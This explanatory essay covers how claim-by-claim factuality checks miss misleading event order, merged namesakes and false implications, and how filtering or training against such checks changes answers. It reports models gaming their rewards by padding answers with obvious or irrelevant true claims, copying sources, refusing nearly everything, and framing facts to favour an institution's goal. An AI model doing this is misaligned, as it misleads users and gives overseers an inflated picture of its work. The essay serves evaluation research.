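An answer made of true pieces can still mislead, because readers draw conclusions from how the pieces fit together. They tend to assume that events happened in the order told, that one event led to the next, and that a name refers to the same person throughout. Words such as "because" and "although" add a claim about cause or contrast. Someone who checks each piece separately may not see these connections.

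Suppose a chatbot summarises a dispute at work:

> Dana's manager cut her hours. Dana stopped answering his messages. She complained to head office.

The cut seems to explain Dana's silence. Swapping the first two events reverses the apparent cause:

> Dana stopped answering her manager's messages. He cut her hours. She complained to head office.

Both versions yield the same three atomic claims. If the claims are true, both versions have a factual precision of 100%, even though they lead readers to blame different people. Neither version leaves out an event, so checking them against a list of required facts wouldn't reveal the difference either.

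### True events in a false order

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a test built from rearrangements like this. It uses 1,303 source texts, about half television transcripts and half literary texts, each with an accurate summary. GPT-4o-mini listed the events of each summary in the order they happened. A program shuffled the list, and the model wrote a new summary in which the events happened in the shuffled order. The model received the events one at a time because it often failed to keep the false order when given them all at once.

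The test has four levels of difficulty, based on the share of event pairs that are in reverse order. The easiest level reverses 80–90% of the pairs, the next two reverse 55–65% and 30–40%, and the hardest reverses 5–15%. A summary with ten events has 45 pairs, so the hardest level would reverse three to six of them.

The table shows each method's AUC, the percentage chance that it scores an accurate summary above a rearranged one. Guessing would give 50. All three methods used GPT-4o-mini.

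| Method | Easiest | Medium | Hard | Hardest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, claim by claim | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| Whole text | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore, claims and order | 69.06 | 68.27 | 65.80 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

FActScore did no better than chance at any level, since the lists of claims contain little or no information about order. Judging the whole text worked better, but not well. Reading the whole text didn't help the smallest models. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 50.90, and two small Llama models scored just under 50, so a very weak checker may miss a false order whether it checks a list of claims or reads the whole text.

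DoveScore is the method that Zheng, Lapata and Pan propose as a remedy. It separates events, such as a resignation, from descriptions that have no place in a sequence, such as the fact that octopuses have three hearts. After checking each claim against the source, a model sorts the true events twice, once by their order in the source and once by their order in the answer. Then

order score = 1 − (pairs of events in reverse order ÷ all pairs of events),

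DoveScore = *α* × (share of events that are true) × (order score) + (1 − *α*) × (share of descriptions that are true),

where *α* is the share of events among all the claims. Suppose an answer has eight events and two descriptions, all true, and seven of the 28 pairs of events are reversed. The order score is 0.75, and DoveScore is 0.8 × 1 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.80. FActScore would give the same answer 1.00.

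DoveScore beat FActScore by 14.8 points on average but beat judging the whole text by only one point, and at the hardest level it did slightly worse than judging the whole text. Checking the order therefore mostly recovered what splitting had lost. The formula also gives every pair of events equal weight. If only one pair in the example were reversed, the score would be 0.97, even if that pair determined who was to blame. The sorting could probably improve, since the model predicts the complete order at once, which takes less computing than comparing events pair by pair.

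### One name, several people

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) studies answers that mix up people with the same name. Llama-2-13B wrote a biography of a Dick Hanley who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to a man known for American football. Wikipedia supports every claim on one page or the other, so the biography gets a FActScore of 100%, but it describes someone who never existed.

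The corrected measure, D-FActScore, first groups the claims that a reader without outside knowledge would take to be about one person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group and checks the whole group against that page alone. If the Hanley biography is matched to the swimmer's page, the footballer's date of death no longer counts as supported.

Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that each belonged to several people with Wikipedia pages. They gave models five retrieved passages per name and asked for a biography. Human annotators then scored 100 biographies from each of three models:

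| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would distinguish | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-2-13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The correction reversed the order of the two weaker models. Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which raised its FActScore, but Tulu was better at telling different people apart. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person.

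An automatic version of the measure found only about half of the problem in Llama's biographies. Its scores fell by 8.9 points after the correction, compared with 16.4 when people did the checking. These are old models, and the names were chosen to cause confusion, so the figures don't show how often current chatbots merge people.

### Truth and implication

Splitting preserves truth if the original text is true exactly when all its pieces are true. *LOREFACT* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a sentence that fails this test under ordinary splitting: "Because Mars has a smaller mass than Earth, it rotates slower than Earth." A decomposer would typically extract two claims, that Mars has less mass and that it rotates more slowly. Both are true, but the sentence is false because the difference in mass doesn't explain the difference in rotation. Splitting can also lose a contrast. "Although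 Marie Curie had studied in Paris, she won two Nobel Prizes" combines two true claims, but "although" suggests that studying in Paris made the prizes less likely.

The summary about Dana is different, since it contains no "because" or "then". In formal logic, "A and B" means the same as "B and A", so the three claims preserve everything the sentences literally state. They lose an implicature, which is something readers infer from the wording but the text doesn't state. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, use the example "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her." Readers will assume that the fight came first and contributed to the decision. If John had already decided before the fight, the sentence misleads them even though both halves are true.

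In their survey of formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos and colleagues apply this argument to splitting and point out that a split can preserve truth without preserving implicature. None of the works they reviewed contained an accepted criterion that guarantees even that a split preserves truth. As a first step, they suggest stating this property in natural logic, a system for reasoning directly with ordinary sentences, and testing whether existing decomposers satisfy it.

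A stricter logical test wouldn't solve the problem of implicature. If a 10% rise in tariffs on France is certain, a logic program will accept the claim that such a rise is possible, but readers will infer that it might not happen. A checker that rejected every inference that isn't strictly valid would also raise many false alarms. Chan and colleagues note, for example, that people reasonably take "it is possible that the Fed will raise interest rates" to mean that it might also not raise them.

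Models can create misleading impressions of this kind when they are given an ordinary commercial or institutional goal. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested 12 model configurations on 160 scenarios, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against it. Each model wrote a neutral summary and another for an institution with a goal, such as getting people to buy a financial product. The goal hardly changed which facts the summaries included. Summaries written with a goal contained 98.5% of the unfavourable facts, compared with 99.6% for neutral summaries.

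The presentation changed. The share of pairs in which the favourable fact came before the unfavourable one rose by about 11 percentage points on average. A judging model also rated the wording of each fact as helping the goal (1), neutral (0) or hurting it (−1), and the average rating rose by 0.20. For example, calling a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900" keeps the number but makes it sound small. A checker with a complete list of the facts would approve nearly all of these summaries. However, the scores measure differences in the text, and a small shift in order may not change anyone's decision.

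### Writing the links down as claims

A defender of splitting can reply that a relation between two claims is itself a claim. The list for the Mars sentence could include a third item, "Mars rotates more slowly than Earth because it has less mass", which a checker could reject. *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) takes this approach by checking whether the claim and the evidence describe the same relation between events, such as one causing or preventing the other.

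Xie and colleagues tested the idea on 1,080 long answers with 5,706 labelled links, covering cause, condition, time and contrast. Three existing pipelines, including SAFE and VeriScore, detected only 1–3% of the links, while the new method detected 80%. It uses GPT-4o to look for a link in each sentence, a search to collect evidence, and a vote among five models to decide whether the link holds. On 50 real political statements, it detected 94% of the links, compared with 22–52% for the older pipelines.

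Finding links is easier than judging them. When the new method identified a link's type correctly, it was right 73.7% of the time about whether the link held. But 78% of the links in the dataset were false, because Xie and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to write faulty ones. Rejecting every link would probably have scored higher, so this result doesn't show that the method can tell true links from false ones.

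The number of possible links is another problem. An answer with *n* claims has *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so 20 claims have 190. If each judgement took 15 seconds, an invented figure, checking the claims would take five minutes and checking the pairs would take more than 47. If the checker wrongly rejected 2% of sound links, about 98% of fully correct answers would fail at least one of the 190 checks. Either event in a pair could have caused the other, so checking both directions would double the number of checks.

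Some kinds of relation need far fewer checks than one per pair of claims. To confirm the order of 20 events, a checker needs only 19 comparisons, because if each event came before the next, the whole sequence is right. Confirming that claims are about the same person takes about one check per claim, once the claims are grouped by person. Cause and contrast have no such shortcut. Someone has to decide which pairs to check, though most don't need it, since nobody will infer anything from a pair like Curie's birthplace and the name of a fellow prizewinner.

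Software can easily find words such as "because" that mark links between claims, but weaker signals are harder to detect. Xie and colleagues' method found no link in a sentence that said coral bleaching had accelerated and "meanwhile" reef fish had declined. It also examines one sentence at a time, so it would probably miss the false cause in the summary about Dana, which is implied across sentences. A dishonest answering model can't be trusted to list the links, and anyone else who chooses them has to read the whole answer and work out what its readers will infer, which is much of the work that splitting was supposed to save a weak checker.

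Chan and colleagues propose giving that job to a language model. The model would list the conclusions people are likely to draw from a claim, a checker would test each one, and the claim's score would be the share of those conclusions that the evidence supports. For the second version of the summary about Dana, the list should include "Dana's silence led her manager to cut her hours", which the dates of the messages could disprove. Chan and colleagues offer no experiment, and they acknowledge that the model may invent irrelevant inferences.

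In the study of political claims by Chen, Sriram and colleagues, an older model missed most of the implied questions. *RCMN* (2026) reports better results on a similar task, with models often able to work out what readers will infer from a message and some context. But they are much less reliable at identifying how the message misleads, especially when that depends on missing information or outside evidence. A weak checker could use such a model to decide what to look up, but not to decide whether the answer is misleading.

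## What happens when answers are filtered or trained to pass piecewise checks?

Filtering an answer claim by claim removes many errors, but it often removes so much else that little or nothing is left. When models were trained to do well on such checks, one gave more correct facts, but others wrote less, refused more questions or added true statements that nobody had asked for. Most of the experiments described so far checked fixed answers, whereas here the check shapes the answer, so anything it doesn't measure can get worse unnoticed.

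### Deleting doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, describe a filter with a statistical guarantee. The user picks an acceptable error rate α, such as 20%. The system splits an answer into claims, gives each a confidence score and deletes those that score too low. Labelled answers determine the threshold:

1. People label every claim in *n* answers to similar questions as true or false.
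2. For each answer, the system finds the highest score that any false claim received.
3. It sorts these *n* scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. In a new answer, it keeps only the claims that score above the threshold.

This procedure, called conformal factuality, guarantees that

P(every claim left in the answer is true) ≥ 1 − α.

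Suppose α is 0.2 and there are nine labelled answers. The highest-scoring false claim in each scored 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.85. Since 10 × 0.8 = 8, the threshold is the eighth-lowest score, 0.60. If a new question is of the same kind as the other nine, the highest-scoring false claim in its answer is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It therefore has an 80% chance of landing in the lowest eight, where the filter deletes it.

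In the chatbot's reply about Marie Curie, the wrong year might score 0.50, the wrong age 0.40, and the true claim that she shared a prize with Henri Becquerel 0.55. The filter deletes all three. Everything left is true, but the reply no longer includes Curie's age, which the user had asked for.

The guarantee applies to whole answers, so an error rate of 20% means that one answer in five may contain a false claim. It is also an average over questions, and the error rate may be much higher for some kinds of question.

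Mohri and Hashimoto tested the filter on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three collections. They scored each claim by how many of five other GPT-4 answers also contained it. For biographies, deleting about half of the claims raised the share of answers with no false claim from about 25% to 80%. Deleting a quarter of the claims in answers to Google search questions raised the share by about 15 percentage points, and so did deleting a tenth of the steps in solutions to maths problems.

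Deletions can also change what an answer conveys. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people with that name and said it needed more information to tell which one the user meant. The filtered answer describes only Sleepy John Estes, a blues guitarist, so a reader would not learn about the others.

The guarantee also assumes that the reassembled text is true exactly when all its claims are true. The false explanation of why Mars rotates more slowly than Earth shows how this assumption can fail. In a maths solution, the filter may delete a step that a later step needs, and the guarantee covers only the truth of the steps that remain.

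### When little or nothing is left

An answer left with no claims has no false ones, so it counts as a success. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, show how much this can matter. They tested two models on three sets of 60 questions, with a system that searches Wikipedia up to three times per question and uses earlier results to write later queries. Without filtering, 56% to 76% of answers were fully supported, depending on the model and the questions. Filtering with a 95% target raised this to 96–97%, but only 4% to 31% of the claims survived, and only 10% to 51% of the answers had any claim left.

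The worst case was GPT-4o-mini on Google search questions. After filtering, 90% of its answers were empty. About 96% of all its filtered answers counted as fully supported, but only 72% of the non-empty ones did.

A newer model did not remove this cost. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), published a month later, Rehman and Yeh let the model decide when to search again. These are the results for GPT-6 Luna on Google search questions:

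| Target | Answers with any claim left | Claims kept | Non-empty answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 65.3% |
| 80% | 79.3% | 63.0% | 78.1% |
| 90% | 51.4% | 36.0% | 84.5% |
| 95% | 17.2% | 10.7% | 89.1% |

The filter removed less on trivia questions, where 51% of answers kept at least one claim at the 95% target. These answers were also better before filtering, with 85% fully supported.

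Some of the loss probably comes from the small number of labelled answers, which was 30 at a time in both experiments. With a 95% target, the threshold is the score at rank 31 × 0.95 = 29.45, rounded up to 30. This is the highest score any false claim received in the labelled set, so one high-scoring false claim determines how much the filter deletes from every other answer.

The confidence scores may also contribute to the problem. In both experiments, a claim scored highly if it resembled a retrieved passage and that passage resembled the search query. "Curie received her second Nobel Prize in 1908" would probably score almost as high as the same sentence with the correct year, 1911. A filter that relies on such scores has to delete many true claims to remove the false ones.

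*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with small specialised models that judge whether a text supports a claim. The small models scored biography claims as well as the language models or better, with far less computing. At high factuality targets, though, every method tested kept few of the true claims.

Chen and colleagues also found that the guarantee fails when the labelled answers differ from the new ones. When they set the threshold using GPT-4's claims and applied it to a small Qwen model's answers, reliability could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. It also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the labelled answers brought reliability back to the target but left many more answers empty. A developer who switches to another model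 may therefore need new labels. The same would be true after training a model to get its claims past the filter, because its claims would no longer resemble the labelled ones.

### Padding an answer with safe claims

A filter can only delete claims, but a model can also raise its factual precision by adding easy ones. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, trained models to do this deliberately. One version wrote biographies full of obvious facts, and another repeated easy facts in different words. The table shows their FActScores, with and without a correction called Core:

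| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |

GPT-2 dates from 2019 and knows very little, but stating the obvious gave it a much higher FActScore than Mistral's ordinary biographies.

Core selects which claims to count before the checker judges them. It looks for the set with the largest total weight in which no claim implies another, where

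weight of a claim = −log P(claim is true, given only obvious facts).

For a biography, the obvious facts might be that the person exists and breathes. Suppose a model, given only these facts about Marie Curie, assigns a 20% chance that she was a scientist and a 5% chance that she was a physicist. The weights are 1.6 and 3.0. A physicist is a scientist, so Core can count only one of the two claims, and it picks the more informative one, that she was a physicist. Core also drops claims that follow from the obvious facts, and can require the selected claims to follow from the original text.

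If an answer contains four versions of the claim that Curie was a scientist and one wrong claim about her age, its ordinary precision is 80%. Core counts the four restatements once, so precision drops to 50%. Core can also penalise answers that hedge by listing alternatives. If an answer contains the claim that a coin landed both heads and tails, a checker that judges the two parts separately would give credit for whichever is right. Core can instead select the combined claim, which is false.

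Core also affects ordinary text, lowering the score of Mistral's ordinary medical answers from 83.4% to 71.3%. It can't detect missing facts, and distinct, informative facts about the wrong subject could pass unless the optional relevance check removes them. Jiang and colleagues trained their models to write badly, so their results show how far padding can raise a score, but not how often ordinary training leads to padding.

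### Rewarding factual precision

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) saw their model pad an answer without being asked to. Unlike the sneaky prover in OpenAI's legibility training, the model was not rewarded for being wrong. When asked in an early experiment who Leon Wildes was, it said that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. A claim-by-claim check would score this answer highly.

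To prevent this, they combined three rewards when training Llama-3.1-8B:

reward = *S* ÷ (*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *S*) + μ*B*,

where *S* is the number of supported claims, *T* is the number of all claims, and *B* is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards precision, the second detail and the third relevance. The weights λ and μ control the last two terms. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

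The table shows averages over six sets of questions. In the last column, GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
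| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

According to the paper's introduction, rewarding factuality alone makes answers much shorter and less detailed. In the table, though, the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 with the precision reward alone. The 1 in the denominator may be the reason. An answer with a single true claim gets 1 ÷ 2 = 0.50, while an answer with 40 claims, 30 of them true, gets 30 ÷ 41 = 0.73. As Amatya and colleagues point out, this term favours the longer of two equally precise answers.

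The answers became less relevant. GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers to those of the model trained for precision, and adding the detail reward widened the gap. Chen and colleagues found that the model had added general statements that were true but had less to do with the question. The relevance reward reversed this and lowered precision by less than two points, but a large detail reward brought the problem back. No people judged the answers, and GPT-4o's preferences may reflect more than relevance.

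Answers did lose detail at an earlier stage of the same project, when the model learned to imitate the most precise of ten sampled answers to each question. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the average number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Selecting answers by precision alone led the model to make fewer false statements but leave out more true ones.

### Do the gains hold up?

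Amatya and colleagues independently repeated the Meta team's method with about a tenth of the training, and their results were much less encouraging. On biographies, precision rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. This doesn't confirm the original result, but the training was too short to refute it.

They also looked for filler, meaning true claims that don't address the request, and found it in 36% of the biographies from this method. They describe this as the model exploiting its reward, but the other methods that produced long answers had at least as much filler, up to 46%. Although filler does increase the reward, this comparison doesn't show that the reward caused any of it.

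Discarding irrelevant claims lowered the precision of the long answers by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general requests. The true effect is probably smaller, because the model that labelled claims as irrelevant was right about only 55% of those it removed, measured on the claims where two human annotators agreed.

Three other methods in the same study show more clearly how content can disappear:

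- FLAME trains a model to prefer answers with higher factual precision. In the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, supported claims per biography fell from 12.0 to 10.6, with no gain in precision. A retraining with a 70-billion-parameter model did reproduce the gain in precision, but a judging model preferred its answers to those of a conventionally trained model only 37.7% of the time. The original paper had reported 51.2%.
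- FAITH learned from short answers to factual questions. Its biographies had the highest precision of all the methods, 37.4%, but an average of only 0.4 supported claims. The cause was training on short answers, not a reward for precise claims, but a precision score would still rank this model first.
- KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct short answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns 2*p* − (1 − *p*) on average. That exceeds 1 only if *p* is above two thirds, so an unsure model does better by refusing. Some training runs ended with the model refusing almost everything, though a run with a different learning rate and a preparatory stage avoided this.

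According to *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), models rewarded for making statements that their sources support learn to copy from those sources, and common defences "only move the hack". Copied text is easy to verify but may not answer the user's question well.

Rewarding only the vital claims would not necessarily help. In the experiment by Wanner and colleagues, 52.7% of the original answers to open-ended requests had at least one unsupported vital claim. After GPT-4o removed the key information, the figure fell to 45.5% because there were fewer vital claims to get wrong. A reward for having no errors in vital claims would therefore tend to favour the incomplete answers, though Wanner and colleagues did not train a model to test this.

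A more direct remedy is to reward coverage. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* prepares a checklist of facts for each question before training and rewards the model for covering it. It also rewards general answer quality and penalises excessive length, which should discourage the model from covering the list by including as many facts as possible. The training still gives the model no incentive to include a fact that the checklist omits.

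### Rewarding correct steps

Step rewards could create similar incentives, depending on how they combine the scores from a process reward model. In the first section, the four steps of the Curie calculation had scores of 0.99, 0.10, 0.95 and 0.99, with the low score for the wrong year. Suppose the model adds ten correct but needless restatements that score 0.99 each, or stops after stating when Curie was born:

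| How the reward combines scores | Original solution | With ten needless steps | First step only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.03 | 12.93 | 0.99 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Product | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

Summing or averaging the step scores rewards needless steps. Taking their product or minimum does not, but the product, the minimum and the average all give a high reward for stopping after one safe step. A large enough reward for the right final answer would remove the benefit of stopping early, because a solution that gives only Curie's date of birth does not answer the question.

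Another design rewards the change in score from one step to the next. The total reward is then the last score minus the starting score, so restating a fact adds nothing unless it raises the score. This works only if each score estimates whether the whole solution so far is correct. If each step is scored separately, as here, the last score is 0.99 and the wrong year in the second step doesn't affect the total.

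These calculations predict which shortcuts would increase a model's reward, not how often training leads a model to take them. The missing addition in Kim and Lee's library problem gives some reason to worry about skipped steps, although their translator's reward came from a verifier that scored whole solutions.
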